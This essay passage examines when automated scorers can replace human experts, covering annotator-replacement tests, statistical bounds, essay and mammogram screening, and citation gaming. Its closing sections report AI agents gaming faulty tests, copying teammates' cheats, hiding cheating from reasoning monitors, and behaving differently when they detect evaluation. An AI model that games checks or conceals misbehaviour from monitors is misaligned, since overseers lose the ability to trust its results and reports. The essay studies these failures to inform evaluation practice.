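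Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to two causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs. Part of the gap may come from how the evaluators presented the task, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

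The table gives the share of comparisons in which other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance, both before and after discussion. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher held strongly after discussion, which were fewer than one in five. The 77% baseline covers only those strong preferences, and only between proposals with very different scores. On most of the proposals, the experts had no shared opinion for a model to match, so a low score there would be weak evidence about the model's ability.

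More time might have helped. A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models, for example, could not search for related work. A REF panel member would find ten minutes a short time to assess an article, and a proposal is in some ways harder because it has no results yet.

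Other researchers use later outcomes instead of expert opinion as the standard. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers on training methods for language models by citations gained per month over their first 15 months. It then measured how closely a model's preferences, based on a short description of each method, matched that ranking. A close match would show that the model can predict citations, but the British experience with citation counts suggests that this would not prove it can recognise good research.

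Models do much better when they can test an idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent with a reliable measure can test many ideas and keep whichever works, so it has less need to recognise the best one beforehand. But people must already have found the failure and agreed on how to measure it.

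### The faults of human assessors

Expert labels take so long to produce that few organisations can collect new ones whenever a new model appears. In the TASTE study, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for a group of five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. With four researchers per question, that comes to 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150.

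Experts also make simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but most human labels come from people working alone. Reading fifteen proposals in 90 minutes could also tire an expert. An evaluator can measure the effect of tiredness by showing the same few cases early and late in a session, just as one can test a model judge by reversing the order of two answers.

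Work that experts have approved may still contain errors. When Cognition prepared FrontierCode 2.0, its reviewers found that the solutions projects had merged often failed in unusual situations. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the merged one. A scorer that treated every merged patch as correct would have learned the maintainers' mistakes as well as their standards.

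People cannot assess some AI outputs without machines. Before the Riemann proof, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard writes on Xena that an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and that compiling the code took a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic. Automated help is also useful for proofs short enough for a person to read. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis by another mathematician appeared. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

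When a program finds a real error that the experts missed, a test of agreement counts it against the program. The Metric Tide's requirement that indicators match the panels has the same drawback. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having someone decide each disagreement on the evidence, without assuming that the expert was right. Something like this happened at Cognition, where an AI agent reported a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. People at the company checked the report, confirmed it, and told the maintainers.

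## What should an automated scorer have to prove before it replaces people?

The Metric Tide made agreement with the expert panels a condition of replacing them, but did not specify how much agreement was enough. Statisticians have since designed tests that give a yes-or-no answer, and essay marking and breast screening have their own standards.

Much of this work uses non-inferiority testing. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the machine and the people are equally good and looks for evidence of a difference. A small study usually finds none, so a poor scorer tested on only twenty cases can look as good as a person. A non-inferiority test assumes that the machine is worse by at least a margin the evaluator fixes beforehand, and the machine passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. With too few cases it fails, so whoever wants to replace people has to supply enough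 evidence that the machine is good enough.

### Leaving out one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. An annotator is anyone who labels items. In a made-up example, three doctors and a model judge each mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The test then works as follows:

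1. Leave out one doctor, Dr A. For each answer, count how many of the other two doctors agree with the judge and how many agree with Dr A.
2. Find the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as Dr A, and the share on which Dr A does at least as well as the judge. If the judge does better on 20 answers, Dr A does better on 25 and they tie on 55, the judge scores 75% and Dr A scores 80%.
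3. Subtract an allowance from Dr A's score, because the machine is cheaper. For experts the recommended allowance is 20 percentage points, so the judge has to beat 60%. A statistical test checks that its lead over this reduced score is more than luck.
4. Repeat the comparison for each of the other doctors, with a correction for the extra chances of a lucky result.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the doctors. With three doctors, that means two.

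In this example the judge wins against Dr A despite being slightly worse. With an allowance of 10 points it would lose, because 100 answers are too few to rule out a real gap of more than 10 points.

The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 30 points, and nearly every model failed below 5. They recommend 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 10 for crowd-workers, since replacing an expert saves more money. But people often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons. An allowance of 20 points would be hard to defend for decisions about dangerous outputs.

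The experiments covered ten datasets and six models, all now old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset on which GPT-4 had agreed with people 85% of the time. That figure excluded ties and this test included them, but the result still shows that a judge with a high agreement rate can fail a formal test of whether it can replace people.

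Results also varied within a single task. In a dataset of skin images, every model that could process images passed the test on colour features, such as the number of colours in a mole, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that relied on one overall result would either use the models to assess borders too or keep paying doctors to count colours unnecessarily.

A weak judge can pass when nearly all the items deserve the same label. In a set of machine-written summaries, people gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top marks, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12. A citation rule that never awards four stars looks accurate for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rare labels more weight.

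A judge gets the highest possible score by always predicting the majority's label, even where the majority is wrong.

### Swapping one member of a panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, which large projects rarely arrange. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. Eleven of the 20 datasets in its experiments could not have met it.

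AltRA-Test draws three human labels at random for each item, then makes a copy of this panel in which the machine's label replaces one of the three. It measures how well the members of each panel agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The program repeats this hundreds of times, each time with a fresh random selection of items and labels. The machine passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the mixed panel's agreement is no lower than the human panel's by more than a margin:

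margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If the human panel's agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56 and still pass. If the human panel's is 0.90, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89. The margin therefore gets stricter as human agreement rises. The multiplier of 0.1 comes from simulations in which Omar and colleagues knew the right answers. Machines that were better than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while worse machines passed less than 5% of the time.

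They then tested 18 current models on the real datasets, which included text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When each model could use the best of up to five kinds of prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure overstates the models' performance, because choosing the best of several attempts on the same items makes a lucky pass more likely. An evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

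Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasiveness. One dataset of simple pictures had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

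A model can pass when compared with a whole pool of people but fail for some groups within it. In a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the full pool, but only one also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

The test is also of little use when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a machine that guessed at random could pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. This would rule out most of the comparisons between AI safety proposals in the TASTE study, where experts agreed about as often as chance would predict. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that no test of agreement can detect errors that the machine shares with the people.

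### Replacing one person or the whole panel

Both tests compare the machine with one person while other people stay on the panel. A pass therefore supports using the machine in place of one annotator, but not replacing all of them with copies of it.

If three doctors each miss 10% of unsafe answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only about one unsafe answer in a thousand. Three copies of one model could all miss the same 10%. Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how pairs of short texts were related, such as whether one followed from the other, using pairs that many people had already labelled. Together, the models reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The researchers estimated that adding any number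 of similar models would hardly have improved this.

Choosing models for their differences worked better than choosing only the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models in panels of five or seven with weaker models that made different mistakes. The panels became more varied and slightly more accurate.

### Errors too rare for the sample

The recommended 100 items may be enough to compare everyday judgements, but they provide very little information about rare and serious errors. Suppose five of the 100 answers are dangerous and the machine catches all five. A machine that misses 45% of dangerous answers would still do this about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 45%.

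If a scorer misses none of n dangerous cases, its highest plausible miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger samples this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how many random outputs people would have to check to find n dangerous ones if 1% of outputs are dangerous.

| Dangerous cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Outputs to check |
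|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 500 |
| 20 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 29,900 |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% bound from 299 to about 473. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, so 300 rewordings of one dangerous request would count as much closer to one case than to 300.

Evaluators sometimes read too much into a test that finds no errors. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a model judge assessed attempts to combine two programmers' conflicting changes to the same code. It accepted no bad solutions in 292 human-labelled cases, and the study concluded that its acceptances could be trusted. Even if all 292 solutions had been bad, the true rate of wrong acceptances could have been about 1%, and because many were good, it could have been higher. A variant of the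 judge then accepted two of the four bad solutions in a set of 20 other cases.

An evaluator can reduce the work by deliberately collecting dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Specialists might write 300 different requests that lead a chatbot to give dangerous answers. The resulting bound applies only to answers like those, but real users may find other ways to get dangerous ones.

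### Correcting a biased scorer

A scorer that is not good enough to judge single cases may still help to estimate a total. Suppose a judge flags 7% of a chatbot's replies as harmful. Some of these are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some harmful replies. People can check a random sample of replies to find out how often each happens. They measure the judge's sensitivity to harmful replies and its specificity, which is the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. The observed rate then has two parts:

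observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automated judge flags 7% of replies as harmful, and its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. The true rate is then (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.85, which is about 2.4%. In 10,000 replies, about 235 would be harmful. The judge would flag 212 of them and 488 of the 9,765 harmless ones, for a total of 700. An uncorrected report would therefore give a harm rate about three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, which comes from 1970s work on imperfect medical tests.

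An evaluator can also apply the correction to the pass mark, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If a developer will accept a true harm rate of at most 3%, this judge should flag at most 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.03, or 7.55%, of the replies. The observed 7% is below that limit, but whether it is far enough below depends on how precisely people have measured the judge's errors.

Here the formula is sensitive to small errors in the measured specificity. If people check 410 replies and about 400 of them are harmless, a measured specificity of 0.95 means the true value could be anywhere from about 0.93 to 0.97. The formula then gives a true rate between roughly zero and 4.7%. Using only the people's labels for the 410 replies, without the judge, would give about 2.4%, plus or minus 1.5 points. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than one based on the human sample alone.

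Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the same human sample more efficiently. It measures how much higher the judge's average is than the people's on the replies both have labelled, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the other replies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method is more precise than the formula in large samples. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. In the example, it would narrow the range to about 1.3 points either way.

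### How much human labelling a judge can save

Narrowing the range from 1.5 points to 1.3 has the same effect as having people check about 550 replies instead of 410. Having the judge score ten million more replies would not narrow the range much further, because the limit depends on how closely its scores follow the people's.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would have needed 2,000 expert labels will still need at least 1,000, even if the judge costs nothing to run.

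Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an automated judge correctly grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge will correctly mark 9% of all the answers as wrong, but it will also mark another 9% as wrong that are in fact right. Half of the answers it marks wrong are therefore right. Only a person can tell which, so the evaluator still needs many human labels.

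An automated judge can agree closely with the correct scores and still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge that agrees with the correct score 85% of the time can still put a model's average up to 15 points too high or too low. It could overrate one model and underrate another, so without further evidence its ranking is safe only if the models really differ by more than 30 points, and the best models often differ by two or three.

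A judge can even reverse a ranking. This happens when it grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In experiments with models from 2024, the saving was less than half, and often far less, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Those models are out of date, but the proof does not depend on which models people use.

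This limit applies only if the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the labels needed by up to three-quarters. Some outputs, formal proofs above all, are also much easier to check than to produce. A developer therefore stands to save the most labels when its best model judges an older or cheaper one, and the fewest when the newest model needs judging, which is when experts' time is scarcest.

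Later studies have refined the calculation without removing the need for people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels an evaluator needs for a chosen precision. It treats experts as the standard for safety and mental health, where the judgements are partly about values. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses an automated judge to reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank models reliably. It still collects human votes, because even a very accurate judge cannot exactly reproduce individual people's preferences.

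Measuring a judge's errors once and reusing the result for every new model saves labels, but the errors can differ greatly between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it assessed one model's answers and only 0.09 when it assessed another's. Using a single set of error rates for two models in this subject produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

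The formula also divides by this quality score, so it magnifies any mistake in the measured error rates. A one-point mistake in the numerator moves the answer by about 1.2 points for a judge that scores 0.85, and by about 11 points for one that scores 0.09. A laboratory that wants to reuse its measurements must therefore first check that the judge's errors are similar for each model, which requires some of the human labels it hoped to avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy by letting the judge's error rates differ between kinds of output.

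### Essay scoring

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American company that runs large examinations, has used software to score essays since 1999. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) published the company's criteria in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Before a program can contribute to candidates' scores, ETS looks for the following:

- The weighted kappa between the program's scores and a human reader's is at least 0.70. Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one.
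- Agreement between the program and a person is no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
- The program's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.
- For each subgroup of candidates, the averages are within 0.10 standard deviations.

The figure of 0.70 is partly a convention. At that correlation, the program's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores. Citation counts for single articles in the 2014 REF did not reach 0.70 in any field. The second criterion adds the human baseline that the 2015 analysis lacked. The rule on average scores is strictest for subgroups because a program can be accurate for candidates overall but inaccurate for some groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that ETS's program, e-rater, gave essays from mainland China higher scores than human readers did.

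Williamson and colleagues considered these figures insufficient on their own, so they also asked whether the program measures the right qualities and how its scores relate to other evidence of a candidate's ability. A program that counted long words might agree well with readers until candidates learned how it worked and used long words to raise their scores.

On the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, a trained reader and a program called e-rater both score each essay. If the two scores are close, the candidate receives their average. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay and the program's score is discarded. Most essays therefore no longer have a second human reader, but a person still reads every essay.

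Texas has gone further with its school tests. According to the Texas Tribune's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on this year's STAAR tests* (2024), a program scores the written answers first, and people rescore about a quarter, including answers it scored with low confidence. No person now reads most of the answers. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year. The program's designers trained it on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored twice, so the evidence for it is still that it agrees with human readers, which doesn't show whether those readers were right.

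### Breast screening

Doctors eventually discover many of the mistakes made in breast screening. A woman whose mammogram looked clear may develop symptoms and be diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, which doctors call an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are new, but others were already there and the readers missed them, so a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

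Sweden's MASAI trial tested an AI system on more than 105,000 women, half of them randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images for the radiologists.

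Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group, and the false-alarm rate was similar, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%. These results were encouraging but incomplete, because some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone.

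The main result came two years after the last screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so the new method passed as non-inferior. The trial did not prove that AI support prevents interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. Even with over 100,000 participants, the result only just met the margin, because fewer than 200 interval cancers occurred.

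The researchers waited to see who became ill, so their standard did not depend on either the software or the radiologists being right.

The evidence supports only the arrangement used in the trial. The software decided which mammograms needed a second reader, and roughly nine in ten no longer got one, but a radiologist still looked at every image. Letting the software clear low-risk mammograms by itself would remove the first reader too, and would require a new trial.

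## What happens to a score once people or models try to raise it?

Researchers and AI developers can respond to a score once a job, a grant or a product release depends on it, whereas a tumour does not change because software will score the mammogram. Their response may make an earlier comparison between the score and expert judgement invalid. Wilsdon and colleagues addressed this problem with the principle of reflexivity, which says that people should anticipate the effects of their indicators and update them.

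A physics department can raise its citation count by doing better research or by having its members cite one another more often. When nothing depends on the count, few researchers cite one another just to raise it, so differences between departments partly reflect the quality of their work. Once funding depends on the count, it also reflects how hard each department has tried to raise it. Any correlation that analysts measured before the change reflects how people behaved then. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

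### Citations and careers in Italy

An Italian reform of 2010 required academics to obtain a national qualification before applying for posts as associate or full professors. For the sciences, the evaluation agency ANVUR calculated each candidate's number of articles, citations and h-index (the largest number h for which the candidate has h articles with at least h citations each). Candidates had to pass a threshold on two of the three. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post. A committee of five made the final decision, but with few exceptions it could approve only candidates who had passed. Researchers' citations of their own work counted.

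In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) looked for citation gaming by measuring each country's "inwardness", the percentage of all citations to its research that came from the same country. A national figure can reveal citation clubs, informal groups whose members cite one another, even when each member's own record looks normal.

Baccini and colleagues compared eleven leading research countries from 2000 to 2016. Inwardness rose slowly in most of them, and the order of the countries hardly changed. Italy started at 20.6%, departed from the trend after the new rules arrived in 2011, and ended with the highest figure. International collaboration also raises inwardness, because a paper with French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries, but Italy had the lowest rate of collaboration in the group. They thought widespread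 strategic citation was the most likely explanation.

The change is smaller in individual records. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, studied more than 15,000 Italian professors and allowed for differences such as how many earlier papers each could cite. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average. They rose in every discipline and at every rank, with very few extreme cases. Some professors may have become more careful about crediting their own relevant work, so the rise need not have been gaming.

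The rise varied with how much a professor stood to gain from the qualification. This variation is better evidence than the average rise that professors were responding to the rules, because a general change in citing habits should have affected everyone about equally.

A 9.5% rise in self-citations can have little effect on a professor's total citations. If 30 of 200 citations are self-citations, the rise adds about three, or 1.5% of the total. But self-citation also advertises a paper. Abramo and colleagues quote an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each extra self-citation brings about three citations from other people within five years. At that rate, the three self-citations would bring nine more, for a total of 212 and a gain of 6%. Excluding self-citations from the count would remove only three of the 12 extra citations. The gain could matter a good deal to a candidate just below the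 threshold, but hardly at all to anyone else.

The same figures can support opposite conclusions about the reform. In 2018 ANVUR reported that Italian universities were converging on higher standards. Baccini and colleagues, writing in Times Higher Education, called the recent rise in Italy's citation impact "in essence, a mirage". Resolving the disagreement would require a measure of quality that nobody had a reason to inflate.

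Butler argued in 2003 that an Australian funding formula based on publication counts had distorted what academics published. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström objected in 2017 that Butler had paid too little attention to the impact of the work.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) funded the Italian country study. INET's *Exposing Citation Gaming and its Institutional Causes* stresses that the gaming appeared even though Italy used several indicators together, as the Leiden Manifesto recommends. But citing one's own papers can raise both the citation count and the h-index, and a candidate needed only two of the three indicators. Using several indicators gives little protection if the same action raises most of them.

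### Choosing what to submit

A university can also raise a score by using citations to choose what it submits, as universities did for REF 2014. If a department submits the 50 most cited of its 100 eligible articles, its average citation count rises without any change in its research or citing habits. The count also becomes less informative, because nearly everything the panel receives is well cited.

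Distortions are hard to measure because universities select what they submit. A change in submissions between two rounds might come from changes in the research, in what universities chose to submit, or in the rules about who must take part. Wilsdon and colleagues also feared that grading impact by numbers would narrow the stories universities told, but the REF kept its written case studies, so nobody has tested that prediction there.

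### Training a model on its score

An AI developer can train a model directly on a score, whereas a professor who wants more citations has to write papers and wait for others to cite them. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly generates answers, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a flaw in the scorer raises the scores of some answers, training will favour those answers whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

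Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the measured score rises. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so a large scoring model stood in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues trained smaller scorers to imitate it, then optimised answers against those. The simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Average true quality followed this formula:

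true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. Quality starts at zero, peaks at d = α / (2β), and then falls. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers generated for each one kept | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

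The measured score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would prefer the answer chosen from 24 million, even though it is no better than an ordinary one.

Random error in the scorer explains only part of this. If errors vary as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better, and the other five points are random error. Choosing higher-scoring answers would still raise quality, but by less than it raises the score. For quality to fall, something else must go wrong, such as the scorer making larger errors on unusual answers than on the ordinary ones it was trained on. A validation sample of ordinary answers contains few such cases.

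Scorers trained on more data withstood more optimisation, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this protection grows very slowly. The improvement a developer can obtain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K, the square of d in the earlier formula, limits how far training may move the model. Raising M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles its logarithm, so the most that training can gain rises by only about 41%. If K grows faster than log M, the model risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

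Model judges with written criteria show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a weaker judge to score its answers. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge is not a panel of doctors or scientists and may have biases, but a constant bias would not make one score fall while the other rose.

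A scorer's agreement with experts before training is a poor guide to how it will perform once a model is trained against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes judges that reason before grading. These judges outperformed simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained models against them.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

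A public benchmark can become less useful even if nobody trains a model on its score. SWE-bench Verified was checked unusually carefully. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that 93 software developers took part, with three reviewing each problem, and that Epoch once estimated an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a much less reliable benchmark. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

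It audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that required details a correct solution did not need. Other tests checked for features not mentioned in the problem. Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so much of the remaining gap between models' scores and 100% was due to flawed problems, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%.

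OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested, from three companies, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. The models had no access to the tests during an attempt, but the projects were public and were probably in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Because flawed tests lowered scores while memorization raised them, readers could not work out the size of either effect from a single percentage.

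OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It retracted that recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests lenient enough to accept incomplete work, but the engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks.

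Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. It could instead submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

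When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always deter other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A reviewer can therefore judge every case correctly and still leave cheats in the record for other agents to find.

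The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One honest agent's warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but in networks of 256 agents the cheating did not carry over to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and real tasks usually have an honest way to pass, so the results are better evidence that cheating can spread than of how often it does. They also suggest that developers should test agents in the teams they will work in, because testing one agent by itself would have missed most of this behaviour.

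### Behaviour that a test does not reveal

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If it does, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Experts who read the same test transcripts could agree perfectly with the automated scorer and make the same mistake about real use.

Training a model against a monitor can also lead it to hide misbehaviour from evaluators. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading models' written reasoning. When the researchers included the monitor's judgement in the training score, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

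Vaid, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that a model can learn to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning even when training penalises only its final actions, and that the hidden cheating carried over to new tasks. Written reasoning with no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model is not cheating. Evaluators also need to check what the model did and compare test results with records of ordinary use.

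### People can be gamed too

Human reviewers are also vulnerable to these problems. REF panel members admitted they struggled to tell a good research environment from a well-written description of one. Vaid cites research showing that models trained on people's preferences tend to agree with users' opinions, which suggests that flattery sways human raters.

Polished writing can also hide a loss of quality. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions after training on an automated score. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a lawyer in a hurry might well have preferred them.

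Human reviewers' slowness gives them one advantage over automated scorers. One reader would need about nine weeks to choose the best of 22,000 answers at a minute per answer, so nobody could optimise answers for a person as far as they could for a program. An academic trying to impress a REF panel gets one attempt every several years and never learns the grade of any individual article. But a developer who trains a scorer to imitate people loses this protection, because the scorer copies some human weaknesses and can grade millions of answers.

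Changing the criteria helps a little. Yang and colleagues dropped a random half of the judge's criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On the science questions, the fall from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because if three criteria reward the same thing and each separately has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. The Italian indicators had much the same weakness.

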